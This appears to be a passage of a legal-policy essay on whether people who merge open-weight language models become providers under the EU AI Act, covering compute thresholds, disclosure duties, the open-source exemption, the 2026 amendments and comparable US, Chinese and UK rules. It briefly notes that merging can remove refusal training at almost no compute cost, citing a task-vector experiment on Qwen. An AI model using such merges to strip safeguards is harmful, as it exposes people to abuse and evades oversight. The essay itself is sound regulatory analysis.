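Some merge authors use more compute because they search for good settings automatically, as Hammoud and colleagues did. Running a language model takes about two operations per weight for each token, so testing 1,000 candidate merges with 8 billion weights each on a million tokens apiece would take about 1.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Even if all of that counted as training compute, it would be only 1/15,000 of the threshold. Someone who fine-tuned the model instead would have to train it on another 5 trillion tokens to reach the threshold.

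Modifiers who don't know the original's training compute can estimate it, and the European Commission accepts an error of up to 30 per cent. If they cannot reasonably be expected to know the figure and cannot estimate it, paragraph 61 (64 in July) provides a fallback:

| Original model | Fallback threshold |
|---|---|
| General-purpose model without systemic risk | One third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP |
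| General-purpose model with systemic risk | One third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025) presents these figures as if they applied to every modifier. That would make the limit for the 8-billion-weight model about seven times too low. The mistake could matter to a company that does a lot of further training, but a merge is far below both figures.

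Original developers face a different rule. According to Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025), changes a developer makes after its large pretraining run appear to be part of the same model's lifecycle and do not create a new model. If Meta merged Llama 3 8B with its own Instruct version, the result would probably still be the same model legally. Anyone else who made the same merge would have to apply the one-third test. The law firm adds that earlier working documents also applied this test to original developers.

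### Whether the parents' training counts

The result would be very different if merge authors had to include the compute used to train the parents. Paragraph 118 of the guidelines (121 in July) explicitly mentions merging. In the July wording, an estimate of a merge's cumulative training compute should include "the training compute used to train the combined model weights".

The table applies three ways of counting to a merge of two fine-tunes of the 8-billion-weight model. It assumes that each fine-tune's author trained on another 20 billion tokens, which takes 9.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP per fine-tune.

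| What counts as the modification | FLOP | Share of the original's compute | Above one third? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The averaging only | About 10¹¹ | Practically zero | No |
| The averaging and both parents' fine-tuning | 1.9 × 10²¹ | 0.27% | No |
| All of that and one parent's pretraining | 7.2 × 10²³ | About 100% | Yes |

The last reading, which would make almost every commercial merge author a provider, is very probably wrong. Paragraph 115 (118 in July) gives "training compute" two meanings. For an ordinary general-purpose model, it means the compute that directly contributes to updating the weights. For models with systemic risk, and for deciding whether a model is one, it means cumulative compute, which is the term the merging rule uses. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its cumulative training compute is above 10²⁵ FLOP. The merging rule therefore seems to apply to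 that threshold rather than to the one-third test.

A second argument is that the rest of the rule also covers models whose training starts from existing weights, as every fine-tune's does. If the rule applied to the compute of a modification, even an hour of fine-tuning would pass the one-third threshold, because all of the original model's pretraining compute would count towards it. But the Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet that threshold.

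Even on the narrow reading, the merging rule may affect the one-third test if the original model has systemic risk, because that model's "training compute" is then cumulative. The guidelines also assume a single original model and don't specify which parent of a merge that would be. The choice hardly matters for two light fine-tunes of one base, but it could matter a great deal if the parents came from separate pretraining runs.

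Ignoring all of the parents' compute would also create a loophole. Suppose four companies each fine-tune the 8-billion-weight model with 30 per cent of its original training compute, and a fifth company merges the results. None of the five passes the one-third threshold, although the merge contains fine-tuning worth 120 per cent of that original compute. Counting the parents' fine-tuning but not their shared pretraining would make the fifth company a provider. It would make no difference to the author of a typical merge, where the parents' fine-tuning adds well under 1 per cent. The guidelines do not set out this approach, but it would suit their purpose better than counting all of the parents' compute or none of it.

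Authors also need to know whether pretraining shared by both parents counts once or twice toward the 10²⁵ threshold. The guidelines don't settle this explicitly. The next table leaves out the small amounts of compute used for fine-tuning and assumes 15 trillion training tokens for each pretraining run.

| Merge | Shared pretraining counted once | Counted for each parent |
|---|---|---|
| Two fine-tunes of one model with 8 billion weights | 7.2 × 10²³ | 1.4 × 10²⁴ |
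| Two fine-tunes of one model with 70 billion weights | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 × 10²⁵ |
| Two separately pretrained models with 70 billion weights | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.3 × 10²⁵ |

Counting shared pretraining once makes more sense, because the developer ran it only once. Otherwise the total would double with every generation of two-parent merges. After four generations, a hobbyist's merge of 8-billion-weight models would be counted as having used 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. With four parents per merge, as in D7, the count would reach that total in two generations. Yet according to *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules*, the threshold currently captures only models at or near the frontier of AI development.

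The last row of the table shows a gap under the narrow reading. The Act would presume that the merge had systemic risk, although neither parent reached the threshold, but the merge's author would have used too little compute to become its provider. The case should be rare, since separately pretrained models seldom merge well. The Commission could also depart from the indicative test and argue that the merging had significantly changed the model's systemic risk.

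### What a provider would have to disclose

A merge author who became a provider would have the duties in Articles 53 and 54 of the Act. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces both articles in their current form. The European Commission limits a modifier's documentation and data duties to the modification, so a merge author would not have to document how Meta pretrained Llama, for example.

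| Duty | What it would involve for a merge | Waived for open-source models |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities | How the author made and tested the merge, and the results | Yes |
| Information for companies that build on the model | What the merging changed about its abilities and limitations | Yes |
| A representative in the EU | An appointment before release, if the author is outside the EU | Yes |
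| A copyright policy | Data used for the merging, often none | No |
| A public summary of training content | Data used for the merging, often none | No |
| Cooperation with the authorities | Answering their requests | No |

The open-source exemption therefore removes the duties that would help most with tracing a merge. Technical documentation should record the modification, which for a merge would mean the parents and the method. Even without the exemption, the author would have to give this documentation only to the authorities, and only on request. The copyright and training-data duties remain, but they cover little when a merge uses no new data.

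The exemption applies only if the licence lets everyone access, use, change and redistribute the model. The author must also publish the weights, the architecture and usage information, including at least the model's input and output types, capabilities and limitations. An author who uploads the weights with an empty model card would not qualify.

Several common licences would also fail to qualify. The Commission rules out bans on commercial use, so a merge with a CC BY-NC 4.0 parent doesn't qualify if its author respects that parent's terms. It also rules out limits based on the number of users, which appears to exclude merges that comply with Meta's Llama licences, because those require companies with more than 700 million monthly users to request separate permission. MIT and Apache 2.0 contain neither restriction. Gemma's and OpenRAIL-M's restrictions are harder to judge, because the Commission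 allows specific limits on dangerous uses if they are proportionate and non-discriminatory. A ban on sexually explicit chatbots, for example, may be too broad.

Making money from the model can also end the exemption. Selling optional support is acceptable, but requiring payment or offering the model only on a site with paid advertisements is not. The Commission also treats collecting personal data as unacceptable unless the sole purpose is security. An author who gates access to a model could therefore lose the exemption by using visitors' contact details for marketing.

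The open-source exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. Their providers must evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and reduce the risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks. Providers of other models have to document their test results, but Article 53 does not require them to test whether the model refuses harmful requests.

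### The amendments of 2026

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act from 27 July 2026. It delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as certain safety components. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide, notes that nothing already in force was rolled back. The duties of general-purpose model providers and the open-source exemption remain. The main change to the chapter on general-purpose models is that the Commission can no longer use an implementing act to make a code of practice generally valid across the EU. Providers can follow such codes to show that they comply.

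Two new bans matter more for some merges. They cover AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without their consent. According to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), they apply from 2 December 2026. A supplier breaks the rules if the system's intended purpose is to produce such material, or if the system lacks adequate safeguards and such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result that requires no significant technical modification.

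These bans apply regardless of how much compute is used, and the Act's general exemption for open-source AI systems does not cover banned practices. The European Union lists data cleaning, refusal training and filters among the possible safeguards. A merge that takes a few minutes to compute could make a lawful image generator unlawful if it destroyed the generator's refusal training and nothing else prevented the abuse. The maximum fine is €35 million or, for a company, 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher.

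The bans apply only to AI systems, and a folder of weights is normally just a model, which someone has to build into a system. A merge author who also offers the model through a website or an app is therefore more likely to fall under the bans than one who only uploads the files. Supply must also be commercial to count as placing a system on the market. The bans mainly concern images, video and audio, so they matter much less for merges of language models.

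### Enforcement since August 2026

The European Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. The Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* gives providers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 until 2 August 2027 to comply. That extra time would cover merges from the Open LLM Leaderboard, which closed in March 2025, if any of their authors counted as providers.

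The Commission can now:

- request a provider's documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance
- test a model itself or appoint independent experts, if the information is insufficient or to investigate systemic risks
- require a provider to comply or to reduce a serious systemic risk
- restrict a model's availability, or have it withdrawn or recalled
- fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

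The Commission can use these powers only on providers, so it cannot demand a list of parents from a merge author who is not one. It could ask Meta for documentation about Llama, but Meta would not normally know what others had merged with it. Companies that build products on general-purpose models can complain to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that handles this work, but a complaint about a merge's undocumented parents would fail if the author had no duty to document them.

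A panel of scientific experts can also warn the Commission about a model that poses a concrete risk at EU level. The Commission can designate a model as having systemic risk even below 10²⁵ FLOP, if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. An extremely popular or unusually capable merge could in theory attract the Commission's attention this way, but an obscure merge with weak safeguards almost certainly would not.

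### Whether compute is the right test

The best argument for a compute threshold is that people can apply it without legal advice or laboratory tests. The European Commission notes that many actors have to work out whether they are providers, so the conditions should be simple to check. If every author had to prove that a change was insignificant, many volunteers would probably stop publishing or publish anonymously.

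A relative threshold also treats models of different sizes fairly. Training on the same amount of text takes ten times as much compute for a model with ten times as many weights, so a fixed limit would catch small changes to large models and miss large changes to small ones. Changes that take a lot of compute usually also involve a lot of new data, which makes the duties on copyright and training content worthwhile. Applying those duties to a merge made without data would create paperwork but provide little information.

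The main objection to the test is that it relies on compute to predict how much a model changes. The Commission reasons that modifications typically involve training on additional data, but most merges don't. Merging can weaken safeguards with almost no compute, as Ma, Shi and colleagues found when they added an uncensored model's task vector to Qwen. The Commission calls training compute an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities. *Training compute thresholds*, an external study on the Act, also discusses how hard it can be to estimate compute for complex architectures.

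Replacing the compute test would not by itself bring unsafe merges under the Act. The underlying condition is a significant change in generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and safeguards are not on that list. A merge that answers more harmful requests may be exactly as capable as its parents. Its systemic risk may not have changed either, because under the Act that term covers only risks specific to the most advanced models. If an ordinary 8-billion-weight merge had lost all its safeguards, a court could therefore still conclude that its author was not a provider.

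For the most advanced open-weight models, the loss of safeguards could count as a change in systemic risk. The European Commission assumes that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee the effects of modifications above the one-third threshold. This implies that the provider should be able to foresee the effects of smaller modifications, including low-compute attempts to remove safeguards. This division makes some sense because a large developer can afford to test what happens when people merge its model with an uncensored one. The division doesn't help with smaller models, whose developers have no duty under the Act to assess systemic risk.

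A test of behaviour would suit merges better than a compute threshold. For example, an author could become responsible if a merge complied with far more harmful requests than its parents. But the law would have to specify the requests, how to judge the responses, and the margin of error. Authors would also have to run the test before they knew whether the law applied to them. A compute threshold avoids these problems but leaves changes that need little compute unregulated.

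### Rules in the United States, China and the United Kingdom

The main US state AI safety laws are aimed at much larger developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for fine-tuning and other material modifications the developer makes to an earlier model. That threshold is about 139 times the compute used to train the model with 8 billion weights. Someone who merged two fine-tunes of a frontier model would not normally qualify as a frontier developer, because the definition depends on the compute the developer has used or intends to use.

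Companies that qualify must publish a report when they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of one. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. These rules could cover a large developer that merged versions of its own frontier model.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the law will require frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, with audits starting in 2028. Neither law targets hobbyists or small companies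 that merge open-weight models.

China regulates services more than published weights. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in effect since August 2023, apply to people and organisations that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China. They exclude research and development that does not lead to such a service. An author who runs a public chatbot on a merge is therefore covered, while one who only uploads the weights may not be. Service providers must use data and foundation models from lawful sources, so an undocumented merge is a legal risk for them. Providers whose services can influence public opinion must also undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms.

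China's technical guidance of February 2024, TC260-003, sets tests for a model's behaviour. The model should refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of questions that it ought not to answer, and no more than 5 per cent of a set that it ought to answer. A service provider could fail by using a merge that has lost its safeguards, however little compute the merging took, or one that has become too cautious. The risks in the guidance include political content that the authorities prohibit, so passing the test is not the same as being safe in the sense that researchers elsewhere use.

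In the UK, the Crime and Policing Bill, which the government introduced in February 2025, would make it a crime to make, adapt, possess or supply a tool made or adapted to create child sexual abuse images. The maximum sentence would be five years in prison. The offence has no compute threshold and does not depend on commercial activity, so a hobbyist who merged image generators for this purpose could commit it. It is less clear whether the offence would cover a general image generator that someone else later misuses, because the definition depends on what the tool was made or adapted for.

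A criminal ban can also make safety testing legally risky, since an author who checks whether an image merge produces illegal material may create some. In November 2025 the UK government proposed letting authorised testers, including AI developers and child-safety organisations, check whether models can produce such material. The European Union's new ban also allows legitimate testing where national law provides a defence. Neither gives an unauthorised hobbyist a general right to run such a test.
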